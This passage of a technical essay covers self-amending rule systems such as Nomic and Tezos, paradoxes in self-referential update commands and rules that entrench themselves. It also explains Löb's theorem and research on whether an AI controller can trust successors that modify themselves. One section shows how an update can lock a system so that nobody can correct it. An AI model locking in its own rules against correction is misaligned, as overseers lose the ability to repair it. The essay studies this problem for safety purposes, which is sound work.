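Suber's *A Game of Self-Amendment* describes Nomic, a game he invented in 1982 in which changing the rules is a move. Douglas Hofstadter published it that June in his *Scientific American* column. Most of the original rules govern how players change the rules. Suber made the rule that awards points boring so that players would soon amend it.

The *Initial Set of Rules of Nomic* contains 29 rules, of which 101 to 116 are immutable and 201 to 213 are mutable. Rule 101 obliges players to obey "all the rules then in effect", so it contains the date that Ross's first premise lacks. According to FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, players can change even an immutable rule if they first vote unanimously to make it mutable. They can then change it like any other mutable rule. The rule that requires unanimity is itself immutable, so players can change it in the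 same two steps.

Nomic inspired at least two designs for computer networks. *Tezos* (Goodman, 2014) proposes a digital currency whose initial rules let its holders approve amendments, including amendments to the approval procedure itself. Goodman wanted to avoid a weakness of Bitcoin, whose users can change its rules only by agreeing to run different software, and whose currency splits in two if some of them refuse.

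Goodman's argument for an internal procedure combines Ross's concern with rules and Suber's concern with acceptance. He admits that a currency has value only because people expect others to accept it, so no rule in the software can force users to follow an amendment. But the procedure gives them something to coordinate on. If a well-known developer tries to change the rules without a vote, users will suspect that he expected to lose one, and they will stay with the existing version.

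The following year, *About τ-chain* (Asor, 2015) gave five definitions of a planned network, which Asor considered equivalent. One was "a decentralized Nomic game". Another was a shared database of rules, with software that can change the rules, obey them, infer new ones and make sure that they are consistent. Tezos, as Goodman presents it, decides on an amendment by counting votes, whereas τ-chain was also meant to test what the amendment means. Asor planned to write the rules in a language whose programs always halt, which makes it easier to prove things about them. The proposal, which predates his preprint on NSO and GS by nine years, mentions consistency but gives no procedure for deciding whether a new rule preserves a protected property.

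### Commands as equations

In the dated argument, each clause determines only what happens the next day. A command can also refer to its own acceptance when the controller has to decide. Suppose each command to the hospital's controller names a condition, and the controller's policy is to accept the command exactly when the condition holds. Let a be 1 if the controller accepts the command and 0 if it rejects it.

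The condition of "Reject this command" is that the controller rejects it, so the policy requires

a = not a,

which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The other elements of a Boolean algebra don't help. If a = a', then a = a ∩ a' = 0 and also a = a ∪ a' = 1, which is impossible when 0 and 1 differ. Of course, the controller will either install the command or not install it. The equation shows that, whichever it does, it breaks its policy.

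"Accept this command" gives

a = a.

Both 0 and 1 satisfy this equation, so the policy does not determine what the controller does. Two controllers could follow it and make opposite decisions.

"Accept this command if and only if you rejected the previous one" gives

aₙ = not aₙ₋₁.

Unlike the similar equation without a solution, this one relates two different moments, and the decision at moment 0, a₀, determines every later decision. If the controller accepts the command at moment 0, it rejects the next, accepts the one after that, and keeps alternating. If it rejects the command at moment 0, it accepts the next and alternates from there.

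Commands can also refer to each other. Suppose the maker of the cabinet's card reader sends an update on the condition that the controller also accepts a new log format, and the maker of the logging software sends that format on the condition that the controller accepts the card reader update. Let a mean that the controller accepts the card reader update, and b that it accepts the log format. Then a = b and b = a, so the controller can accept both or reject both. If the logging company instead wants its format accepted only when the card reader update is rejected, then a = b and b = not a, so a = not a, and no decision satisfies both conditions. If each company wants its update accepted only when the other's is rejected, then a = not b and b = not a, so the controller must accept exactly one, but the conditions don't determine which.

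Bolander draws such cases as graphs, with an arrow from each sentence to whatever it refers to, and calls a sentence indirectly self-referential if it lies on a cycle. If each command on a cycle depends only on the next, either directly or through a "not", then an odd number of "not"s leads to a = not a, and an even number leads to a = a.

Paradoxes can arise even if cycles are forbidden. Bolander describes one found by Stephen Yablo in an infinite list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are false. The equivalent for commands is an infinite list in which the controller must accept each command if and only if it rejects every later one. If the controller accepted one command, it would have to reject all the later ones. But then the next command's condition would be met, and the controller would have to accept it. So the controller can't accept any of them, but if it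 rejects them all, every condition is met and it has to accept them all. No command refers to itself, even indirectly. A finite list would not produce the paradox, because the controller would accept the last command, which has none after it, and reject the rest.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to let a condition refer only to earlier decisions. When command n arrives, a₀ to aₙ₋₁ already have values, so the condition for aₙ has a value too, and by induction every decision is determined. Conditions can contain "not" without restriction. The remedy rules out "Reject this command", "Accept this command" and Yablo's list. It also rules out the two suppliers' updates, since at least one of them must refer to a decision the controller has not yet made. The suppliers can avoid this problem by combining their updates into one.

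GS is less strict because its formulas can relate values at the same moment. The formula "aₙ = not aₙ" is legal but has no solution, so the realizability test rejects it. The formula "aₙ = aₙ" passes the test and lets the software choose the value of aₙ.

Another remedy is to give each command a level and let it refer only to commands on lower levels, as Tarski did with his languages. The difficulty is in assigning the levels. Meadows retells an example of Saul Kripke's in which John Dean states that everything Nixon has said about Watergate is false, while Nixon states the same of Dean. Each statement would have to be on a higher level than the other, and neither speaker can find out what levels the other has used. Senders who do not know each other's commands have the same problem. Meadows thinks the example proves less than Kripke wanted, since the failure of one way to assign levels does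 not rule out others. A natural way for a controller is to assign levels by order of arrival. A later command can then refer to an earlier one but not the reverse, which makes this remedy the same as the one based on time.

The third remedy permits references in any direction but requires the conditions to be monotone, meaning that accepting more commands never makes a condition fail. "Accept this if you accept the log format" is monotone, while "accept this if you reject the log format" is not. The possible sets of accepted commands, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice, which is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, every monotone function on a complete lattice has a least and a greatest fixed point. Here, a fixed point is a set of decisions that satisfies every condition.

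For finitely many commands, the controller can find the least fixed point by starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding the commands whose conditions hold. In an example with four commands, the first has no condition, the second requires the first, and the third and fourth require each other.

1. With nothing accepted, only the first command's condition holds, so the controller adds it.
2. Now the second command's condition holds too, and the controller adds that one.
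3. Nothing further changes, so the result is to accept the first two commands and reject the others.

Monotonicity guarantees that once a condition holds, it keeps holding, so the process cannot reverse a decision. The result is the least fixed point because any other fixed point contains the empty set and therefore, by monotonicity, the set reached at every later step.

Starting with all four commands and removing those whose conditions fail would give the greatest fixed point, which here accepts all four, including "Accept this command" and the two suppliers' updates. The least fixed point never accepts a command whose only support is itself, which is sensible when senders may be hostile. But it also rejects the suppliers' updates, although accepting both would satisfy each supplier. The GS recurrence uses a greatest fixed point, since it starts with every output the formula permits and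 removes those that lead to a dead end.

The fourth remedy comes from Kripke's theory of truth. Meadows presents it as a series of guesses, each with a set of sentences counted as true and a separate set counted as false. Both sets start empty. At each stage we evaluate every sentence using the previous guess. "Not A" is true if A is false and false if A is true. "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and false if either part is false, even if the other has no value. "It is true that A" gets A's value once A has one. Sentences that gain a value keep it, and there are only countably many sentences, so the process must reach a stage, possibly after infinitely many others, where nothing changes and "it is true that A" is true exactly when A is.

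Kripke's method allows "not". The third remedy had to forbid it because accepting one more command could turn a condition containing "not" from true to false. In Kripke's method, a guess grows by giving values to sentences that had none, and "not A" gains its value when A does. The operation is monotone under this ordering of guesses, so it too has a least fixed point. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a value at that fixed point.

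When applied to commands, the method leaves "Reject this command", "Accept this command" and the suppliers' pair undecided, but it settles some other commands that refer to themselves. Suppose a command's condition is that the controller either has accepted the log format or rejects this command. If the controller has accepted the log format, the condition holds regardless of the second part, and the controller accepts the command. If it has rejected the log format, only the self-referential part remains, and the command is undecided. Whether the command can be decided therefore depends on the facts as well as its wording.

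| Command | Only earlier times | Levels | Least fixed point | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject this command" | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | undecided |
| "Accept this command" | forbidden | forbidden | reject | undecided |
| "Accept if you rejected the previous command" | decided once a₀ is fixed | decided, with order of arrival as the level | forbidden, because of "not" | decided once a₀ is fixed |
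| Two commands, each conditional on the other's acceptance | forbidden | forbidden | reject both | both undecided |

A controller cannot remain undecided, because it has either installed an update or not. The natural default is to leave undecided commands uninstalled, but then no condition may refer to the default. For example, the command "accept this if you reject it or leave it undecided" cannot consistently be accepted, rejected or left undecided, because its condition fails if the controller accepts it and holds otherwise. Waiting solves this problem too, because at the next moment "the controller did not install command 7" is an ordinary fact about the past that later commands can use safely.

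Dependence on earlier times is the best of the four options for a controller that receives updates one after another, because it always gives a single decision without needing a default and rules out little that a sender could reasonably want.

### A rule that protects itself

A test that protects only P can fail after two updates. On the first evening, someone sends the hospital's controller a specification that still requires a log of every opening but accepts any future update. The specification entails P, so the controller adopts it. On the second evening, the same person sends a specification that doesn't require a log, and the controller accepts it under the new test.

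A clause of the Brazilian constitution lists matters that no amendment may abolish, but does not list itself. Some lawyers have therefore argued that one amendment could repeal the clause and another could abolish what it protected. Lawyers call this method double amendment, and *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) discusses the Brazilian case. A clause can guard against it by also protecting itself, as in Suber's example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended", from *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*.

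The controller's version of this defence is the following rule, R:

Accept a new version only if it entails P and contains R.

Suppose the first version, N₀, entails P and contains R. Then every later version does too, which we can prove by induction.

1. N₀ has both features by assumption.
2. Suppose Nₖ has both. Nₖ₊₁ is either Nₖ again, in which case nothing has changed, or a new version that passed the test in Nₖ. That test is R, so the new version entails P and contains R.

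The proof assumes that every change goes through the test and that the controller applies the test correctly. Without the words "and contains R", step 2 would establish that Nₖ₊₁ entails P but not which test Nₖ₊₁ applies, so the proof would cover only one update.

R mentions itself, and languages differ in whether they can express it. In a language with enough arithmetic, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence equivalent to "the next version entails P and this sentence". In NSO no sentence can name itself in brackets, but a designer can try to approximate R:

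- R₀: the next version entails P.
- R₁: the next version entails P and R₀.
- R₂: the next version entails P and R₁.

Each of these is a sentence of NSO with one more layer of brackets than the one before. But R₀ protects P for only one update, R₁ for two and R₉₉ for a hundred. An attacker who waits until the protection runs out can remove P.

For the warehouse robot, let P be "h = 0 or m = 0" and let u be the next version. NSO then has no sentence R that does not contain its own name but is equivalent to "u entails {P} and {R}".

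1. Among all sentences equivalent to R, choose one with as few layers of brackets as possible.
2. The largest u that R permits is "P and R". In an atomless algebra, a formula can single out an element only if we can build that element from the formula's own constants. So "P and R" is equivalent to a combination of the sentences in R's brackets, which have fewer layers than R.
3. Now put 0 for m. P becomes true, and R doesn't change because it restricts only u. R is therefore equivalent to a sentence with fewer layers, which contradicts the choice in step 1.

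If R had no brackets, its only constants would be 0 and 1, and "P and R" would have to be contradictory or valid, but it is neither.

GS names specifications with the same brackets, so a GS specification cannot contain its own name either. GS can avoid needing such a name by keeping the test separate from the versions being tested. In the update rule from the previous section, the version in force is an output yₙ and the rule itself never changes, so the same test applies to every version. The test then belongs to the interpreter, or to a permanent specification that the interpreter runs, and has the same role as Ross's unwritten norm. The drawback is that no update can improve the test.

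An interpreter could also check R as text by requiring each new version to include R's exact wording. If a specification is a list of statements that must all hold, including that wording guarantees that R is in force. But the check would reject a version that expresses the same rule in different words.

### Rules that nobody can correct

GS can express one further rule that needs no name for itself. It uses the variable for the current version:

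If xₙ ∩ yₙ₋₁' = 0 and xₙ ≠ 0, then yₙ = xₙ. Otherwise, yₙ = yₙ₋₁.

The rule is well defined and realizable, but it accepts only versions that entail the whole of the current one, so it preserves mistakes as well as P. If an early version mistakenly forbids the cabinet from dispensing insulin on Sundays, every later version will forbid it too.

R permits a less obvious form of the same problem. Because it uses "only if", it limits what a version may accept without obliging it to accept anything. A version that contains R, entails P and refuses all updates passes the test, and once the controller adopts it, nobody can change anything again. A designer can prevent this by replacing "only if" with "if and only if". Each version must then accept every realizable update that entails P and contains the rule, so no sender can lock out later senders. But then no version can permanently protect a second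 property, because the next update may remove it.

The choice of fixed point also matters here. A version is safe if it entails P and accepts only safe versions. This definition is circular but monotone, so it has a least and a greatest fixed point. The least fixed point starts with the versions that entail P and accept no updates, then adds those that entail P and accept only versions already included, and so on. Every chain of updates from one of its members therefore ends in a version that accepts no updates. The greatest fixed point contains every version that entails P and can lead, through accepted updates, only to versions that also entail P. A controller that has to stay correctable needs the greatest fixed point, although the least was the cautious choice for commands.

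Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited legal power that correspond to the two wordings of R. As Suber explains, a self-embracing power can do anything, including permanently limit or abolish itself, while a continuing power lasts because it cannot reduce itself. The controller's power to change is self-embracing under "only if", at least in that it can end itself, and continuing under "if and only if". *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* compares the legal problem to the old question of whether an omnipotent being can bind itself, where either answer implies that the being is not omnipotent. The designer of a controller does not need omnipotence and can choose which limit to accept.

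Neither wording helps if P is wrong. Suppose P is "the cabinet opens only to a nurse's card", and the hospital later replaces its cards with fingerprint readers. Every accepted version must entail P, so once the last card stops working, no accepted version can let anyone open the cabinet. The induction that protected the hospital from a hostile message also prevents its staff from repairing the rule.

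One compromise, as in Nomic, is to make a protected rule hard but not impossible to change. The hospital could allow a change to P if the chief pharmacist and the head nurse both approve it and a week passes before it takes effect. Goodman's design for Tezos adds a trial, in which amendments first run in a test environment and currency holders can recall those that cause trouble. With any such procedure, the induction proves only that P holds in every version until someone uses the procedure.

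The exceptional procedure also needs protection from ordinary updates. If one ordinary update could change "both approve" to "either approves", and another could then drop the approval altogether, an attacker could use the double amendment again. R therefore has to cover the procedure as well as P, and changes to the procedure should have to go through the procedure itself. Nomic treats its unanimity rule this way.

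## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

So far, each update has been a specification that the controller could compare with the protected property P. The hospital may instead want a successor that chooses its own actions and performs each one only after proving it safe. The present controller cannot check those actions one by one, because it does not know which ones the successor will choose, so it has to approve the successor's way of reasoning as a whole. Löb's theorem makes this difficult in any theory with enough arithmetic.

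### The theorem and its proof

Let F be a theory with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, and let □A be the sentence expressing that F proves A. Löb's proof relies on three facts about □, called the derivability conditions.

1. If F proves A, then F proves □A.
2. F proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. F proves □A → □□A.

The first holds because a proof is a finite string of symbols, which F can check by calculation. The second holds because adding one line to a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A gives a proof of B. The third states that F can itself carry out the argument for the first.

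Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955:

If F proves □A → A, then F proves A.

To prove it, assume that F proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "if F proves D, then A". Each line below is a theorem of F.

1. □A → A, by assumption.
2. D ↔ (□D → A), by the diagonal lemma.
3. D → (□D → A), from line 2.
4. □(D → (□D → A)), from line 3 by the first condition.
5. □D → □(□D → A), from line 4 by the second condition.
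6. □D → (□□D → □A), from line 5, by applying the second condition to □(□D → A).
7. □D → □□D, by the third condition.
8. □D → □A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □D → A, from lines 8 and 1.
10. D, from lines 9 and 2.
11. □D, from line 10 by the first condition.
12. A, from lines 9 and 11.

The sentence D is "If this sentence is provable, then A", which is adapted from the sentence in Curry's paradox, "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 0".

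Anyone who relies on F believes □A → A for every sentence A, which means that whatever F proves is true. F itself can prove □A → A only if it also proves A, in which case the implication is no help.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "F does not prove 0 = 1", which means that F is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if F proves this sentence, it also proves 0 = 1. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

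Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability, as Ahrenbach (2024) recounts in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. If H is equivalent to □H, then F proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem F proves H. "This sentence is provable" is therefore provable, although nothing settles whether "This sentence is true" is true.

The theorem also settles the case of the two suppliers whose updates each depend on the other. The conditions a = b and b = a allowed the controller to accept both or neither. Suppose instead that the controller accepts each update exactly when F proves that it accepts the other, so that a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. If F proves "a and b", it proves each separately, so both conditions hold and the controller accepts both updates. F can prove this conditional, □(a and b) → (a and b), so by Löb's theorem F proves "a and b". Researchers have used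 the same argument to write programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. Ahrenbach cites this work, including Andrew Critch's version for programs with limited time to search for proofs.

### Approving a successor that acts on proofs

The problem arises even when a machine's assistant only proves theorems. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that is allowed to perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory F, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can then infer □A (that A is provable in F), but it cannot infer A without □A → A. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed. The same difficulty arises without an assistant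 if the machine finds a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A itself is too long to write out.

A designer can handle these two cases by letting □A license whatever A licenses. Weaver gives two more cases where this doesn't work. In one, the machine has proved "A or □A". Either half would justify the action, but the machine may be unable to prove A, □A, □□A or any longer sentence in that series.

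In the other, the machine has proved that F proves A(n) for every number n, but it cannot prove "for every n, A(n)". Every consistent theory of this kind has such an A. For example, let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in F". F proves that it proves every A(n), by considering two cases. If n is not the code of such a proof, a calculation in F confirms this. If n is the code of such a proof, F is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). A theory that could always pass from "F proves each case" to "every case holds" would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

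*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, posed the harder problem in which the successor also acts. In the hospital example, P is "the controller logs every opening". The present controller performs an action b only if it has proved in F that P holds if it does b. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The natural argument for approving the successor has four steps.

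1. The successor performs an action b only if F proves "if the successor does b, then P".
2. Suppose the successor performs some action b. Then F proves "if the successor does b, then P".
3. Therefore, if the successor does b, then P.
4. The successor does b, so P.

The third step moves from □A to A, where A is "if the successor does b, then P". By Löb's theorem, the controller can justify this step only for actions for which F already proves A. It would have to prove A for each action the successor might take, which is the work the successor was meant to do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They also required that a solution work when the controller can't predict what the successor will do, a condition they named the Vingean principle.

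A puzzle that Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox shows why unlimited trust would be dangerous. Suppose the cabinet must open for an inspection at least once, on any night. Each night's controller may leave the job to the next controller if it can prove that the cabinet will then open on some later night. The next controller will either open the cabinet or have a proof that it will open later. If each controller could infer from the existence of such a proof that its conclusion is true, it could prove that the cabinet would open later, and so leave it shut. Every controller would reason this way, and the cabinet would never open.

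### Ever weaker theories

The third step is legitimate if the successor uses a weaker theory than the controller. Let F₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let F₁ be F₀ plus the axiom "if F₀ proves A, then A" for every sentence A. Let F₂ be F₁ plus the corresponding axioms for F₁, and so on. If the axioms of F₀ are true, so are those of every later theory.

A controller that uses F₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses F₉₉, which can approve one that uses F₉₈. After a hundred replacements, the controller uses F₀ and cannot use this argument to approve another successor. The rules R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, each of which protected P for one more update, ran out in the same way. Each new controller can also prove less than the one before it, although the hospital presumably wants its controllers to improve.

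Logicians can extend the sequence beyond the finite numbers, beginning with a theory F_ω that contains every Fₙ. A controller that uses F_ω can approve a successor that uses any Fₙ, but it has to choose a particular n, after which only n replacements remain. In general, the theories are indexed by ordinals, and no sequence of ordinals decreases forever, so the replacements eventually run out.

### The constructions of 2013

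Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two ways to keep the chain going. One of them, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory with a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Call the theory F_κ. Besides arithmetic, it has the following axiom for every formula A(κ):

If κ > 0 and F_κ proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

In this theory, if a statement is provable, then it holds with κ reduced by one. We can prove by induction that the theory's axioms are true for every value of κ.

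1. If κ = 0, the axioms claim nothing, because the condition κ > 0 fails.
2. Suppose the axioms are true when κ = n. Then everything that F_κ proves is true when κ = n, so A(n) is true whenever F_κ proves A(κ). This is exactly what the axioms claim when κ = n + 1.

The hospital's controller could follow a rule to act only after proving that the next κ steps are safe, and its successor could follow the same rule using the same theory. The controller first checks that the installation step is safe. If κ = 0, there is nothing more to prove. If κ > 0, the successor's proof that κ steps are safe guarantees κ − 1 safe steps, and the installation step brings the total to κ. The controller can therefore approve the successor, provided it knows that the successor will always find some permitted action, such as doing nothing. The successor can approve another in the same way, with no loss of strength.

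From outside, we can conclude that n steps are safe for every n, since the theory is sound for every value of κ. The controller cannot conclude this, because F_κ does not prove that κ is greater than 0. The method also suits some goals better than others. If the rule were "the cabinet opens for inspection within κ steps", the controller would have to allow for κ = 0 and open the cabinet at once. That prevents endless postponement, but the controller could never delegate the job.

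The other construction is an endless sequence of different theories, none of which falls below a chosen level of strength. The sequence Fₙ, Fₙ₋₁ and so on might suggest that this is impossible, but a countdown from a number that doesn't exist makes it possible, at least if each theory only has to prove that the next is consistent. Let F be Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Let Con₁ be "F is consistent", Con₂ be "F with Con₁ added is consistent", and so on. The theory Wₖ consists of F and one further axiom:

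If x is the code of the first proof of a contradiction in set theory, then Conₓ₋ₖ.

Set theory here means the standard system ZF. We assume that ZF is consistent, so no such x exists and every Wₖ is true. But Wₖ does not prove that no such x exists, so reasoning within Wₖ has to allow for both possibilities.

1. If x exists, it is greater than k, because F can check by calculation that no number up to k is such a code. The axiom then gives Conₓ₋ₖ, which implies that Wₖ₊₁ is consistent, since the countdown in Wₖ₊₁ is one step shorter.
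2. If x does not exist, set theory is consistent. Set theory proves every axiom of Wₖ₊₁, so Wₖ₊₁ is consistent too.

Weaver calls the 2013 constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", meaning that they depend on numbers with no definite value in the ordinary sense. He adds that the problem as posed probably has no other kind of solution. His own solution for successors that act is of the same kind.

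### Assertibility in place of truth

Weaver's main proposal changes what the machine has to conclude. Instead of "A is true", it concludes "A is assertible", meaning that A has a perfect rational justification. Write J(A) for this. Among his axioms are

- A → J(A),
- J(A → B) → (J(A) → J(B)),
- J(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, J(A(n)).

The converse of the first axiom, J(A) → A, is not an axiom. Weaver regards it as circular because it asserts that all justifications are sound, including any that rely on it. His logic also omits the general law that every sentence either holds or fails. A sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible" then causes no contradiction. If L holds, it is assertible by the first axiom and not assertible by its own content, so L is false, but without J(A) → A the argument goes no further.

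One more axiom states that all the axioms listed so far, including those of arithmetic, are assertible. The resulting theory proves that everything it proves is assertible. The argument goes through a proof line by line, using the facts that the axioms are assertible and that if A and A → B are assertible, so is B. This result doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the conclusion is J(A) and not A.

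Weaver then adds the rule that whenever A licenses an action, J(A) licenses it too. The machine can therefore act on the assistant's report, because □A now leads to J(A). From "A or □A", the machine derives "J(A) or J(A)". From "F proves every A(n)", it derives J(A(n)) for every n and hence J(for every n, A(n)).

The guarantee that such a machine will not act on falsehoods comes from outside its theory, and the engineers can rely on it only if they already trust the original arithmetical axioms. Weaver proves that if those axioms are true, the extended theory never proves J(A) for a false sentence A of arithmetic, nor J(J(A)) and so on. Consistency alone is not enough, because if the original theory is Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the extension proves J(0 = 1). His axioms for J would also hold if every sentence counted as assertible, so the machine's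 proof that its theorems are assertible gives little assurance by itself.

For a successor that acts, the controller has to approve all its future judgements at once, which the rule above doesn't cover. One of Weaver's answers is to let the successor prove theorems but not act, which reduces the problem to that of the assistant. His other answer is to repeat J a certain number of times. The first agent acts after proving that the goal is assertible to degree κ₁, the second uses degree κ₂, and so on, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on without end. Each agent can approve the next because the next agent's degree is one lower. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all the equations, because they would have to decrease for ever, but any finite number of the equations is consistent, so all of them together are too. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number.

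### Stronger assumptions and weaker arithmetic

The approving theory can also be stronger than the one it approves, as in the sequence F₀, F₁, F₂. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the principle "if F proves A, then A" in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. They assume that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove there is one. This lets them build a model of higher-order logic inside higher-order logic and show that A has the same meaning inside and outside the model. If F proves A, then A is true in the model and therefore holds.

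The principle does not contradict Löb's theorem, because it applies only to proofs that do not use the cardinal assumption. If a successor needed the assumption for its own proofs, its controller would have to assume a larger cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar extend the method to a counterpart of parametric polymorphism, which requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute that employed Fallenstein, explains that Kumar and collaborators had already formalized in HOL4 what it means for something to be provable in HOL. The project's practical value is this machinery, which lets a designer have a computer check the step from "provable" to "true" for a particular pair of theories, although the logical limit remains.

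From the 1990s onwards, Dan Willard weakened arithmetic until a theory could prove its own consistency. His self-verifying theories take subtraction and division as basic and treat addition and multiplication as relations between three numbers. They cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. The usual proof of Gödel's second theorem needs this fact to handle the codes of formulas, so it doesn't work for these theories, and they prove their own consistency for certain restricted methods of proof.

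A controller would gain little from this, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The consistency of the successor's theory would guarantee that it never proves 0 = 1, but not that an action is safe whenever the successor proves it safe. The controller would also have to calculate doses without ordinary multiplication.

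### Degrees of confidence

If a system holds beliefs with probabilities, Löb's proof can fail at the second derivability condition. Suppose the system counts as believing a sentence when its probability is at least 0.9. It can give 0.9 each to A and "if A then B" but only 0.8 to B, so it believes the first two and not the third. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents trust their successors.

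Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a system can have nearly perfect knowledge of its own probabilities. Write Pr(A) for the probability of A. They proved that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the following condition for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

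Let G be a probabilistic liar sentence, equivalent to "Pr(G) < ½". If Pr(G) were below ½, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and hence to G, which is a contradiction. If Pr(G) were above ½, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and hence probability 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. Pr(G) must therefore be exactly ½. The system then assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, but it cannot be certain whether Pr(G) is below ½, so no contradiction follows.

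The proof establishes that such probabilities exist but does not give a way to compute them. To leave decisions to a later version of itself, a controller also needs to expect its probabilities to be accurate, not just know what they are.

Logical induction comes closer to this. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them day by day. The probabilities act as prices, set so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They prove a form of self-trust: the method's present probability for A, given that its probability for A on a certain later day will be above p, is at least about p. Any shortfall below p disappears only in the limit, and nobody can name a day by which it is small. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical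 problems. Finally, the theorem concerns beliefs, whereas a controller needs to trust a successor's actions, which affect the world.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a method that estimates how likely a sentence is to be true, using arguments weaker than proofs. Such a heuristic estimator would treat two quantities as unrelated until given an argument that they are related, and would then revise its estimate. They suggest that it might plausibly trust itself where a proof system cannot, though at the time they knew of no estimator with all six of the basic properties they wanted.

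### Trust without proof in work from 2025

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. The term comes from a comparison between an agent's successive versions and identical tiles across a floor.

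Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. If outcomes depend only on what the agent does, and not on how it came to do it, it never strictly prefers a plan that includes modifying itself, because for every such plan there is one without self-modification that produces the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that fixes everything in advance never has to trust a later decision, so the result doesn't address what the Vingean principle requires.

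In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and at the second press it doesn't remember the first. It receives 10 dollars for pressing green twice, 5 dollars for pressing red twice and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, and it would gain by modifying itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself, assuming such traps never arise. They criticize their own result because the agent's trust then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

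They therefore try other assumptions, including one named Faith in Joint Argmax. Roughly, the agent expects a choice it makes later to turn out at least as well as one it could fix now. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal follow-up, allows this expectation to be wrong by a small amount ε. The agent may then prefer a self-modification by at most ε. The error does not grow, but the obstacle remains unless the error shrinks to zero, as the agent learns, for all the later choices that modifications could affect.

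Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as mathematical sketches. The theorems replace the logical obstacle with an assumption about the agent's expectations. A designer could at least test that assumption, whereas no amount of testing would let F prove its own soundness.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Löb's theorem also causes problems for standard logics of knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach notes that the most common logic of knowledge, S5, satisfies all three derivability conditions when □A is read as "the agent knows A". S5 also has a Truth axiom: if the agent knows A, then A is true. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every sentence, including contradictions. The usual logic of belief, KD45, has no Truth axiom, but it requires beliefs to be consistent, which is enough to imply that the agent believes every sentence.

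Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics that drop the third condition, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it, or believe something without believing that it believes it. The first logic instead requires an agent that believes A to consider it possible that it knows A. The second requires only that the agent's evidence not rule this out.

The knowledge half of these logics is not safe if self-reference is allowed, because both logics keep the Truth axiom and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Self-reference permits a sentence λ that is equivalent to "the agent does not know λ".

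1. If the agent knows λ, then λ is true by the Truth axiom, so the agent does not know λ. Therefore the agent does not know λ.
2. Line 1 is what λ states, so λ is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows λ, which contradicts line 1.

Giving up the third condition doesn't help, because the argument never uses it. The argument does not apply to the belief operator, which has no Truth axiom. But even a consistent logic of belief would not give the controller what it needs. If its successor's beliefs are the sentences that F proves, the third condition is a fact about F, so the designer cannot drop it.

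### Löb's theorem and NSO

Asor's logic NSO instead lacks the diagonal lemma. If □A is read as {A} = 1, the NSO sentence expressing that A is valid, then the theorem's three derivability conditions all hold.

1. If A is valid, {A} = 1 is a true equation between fixed elements, so it is valid too.
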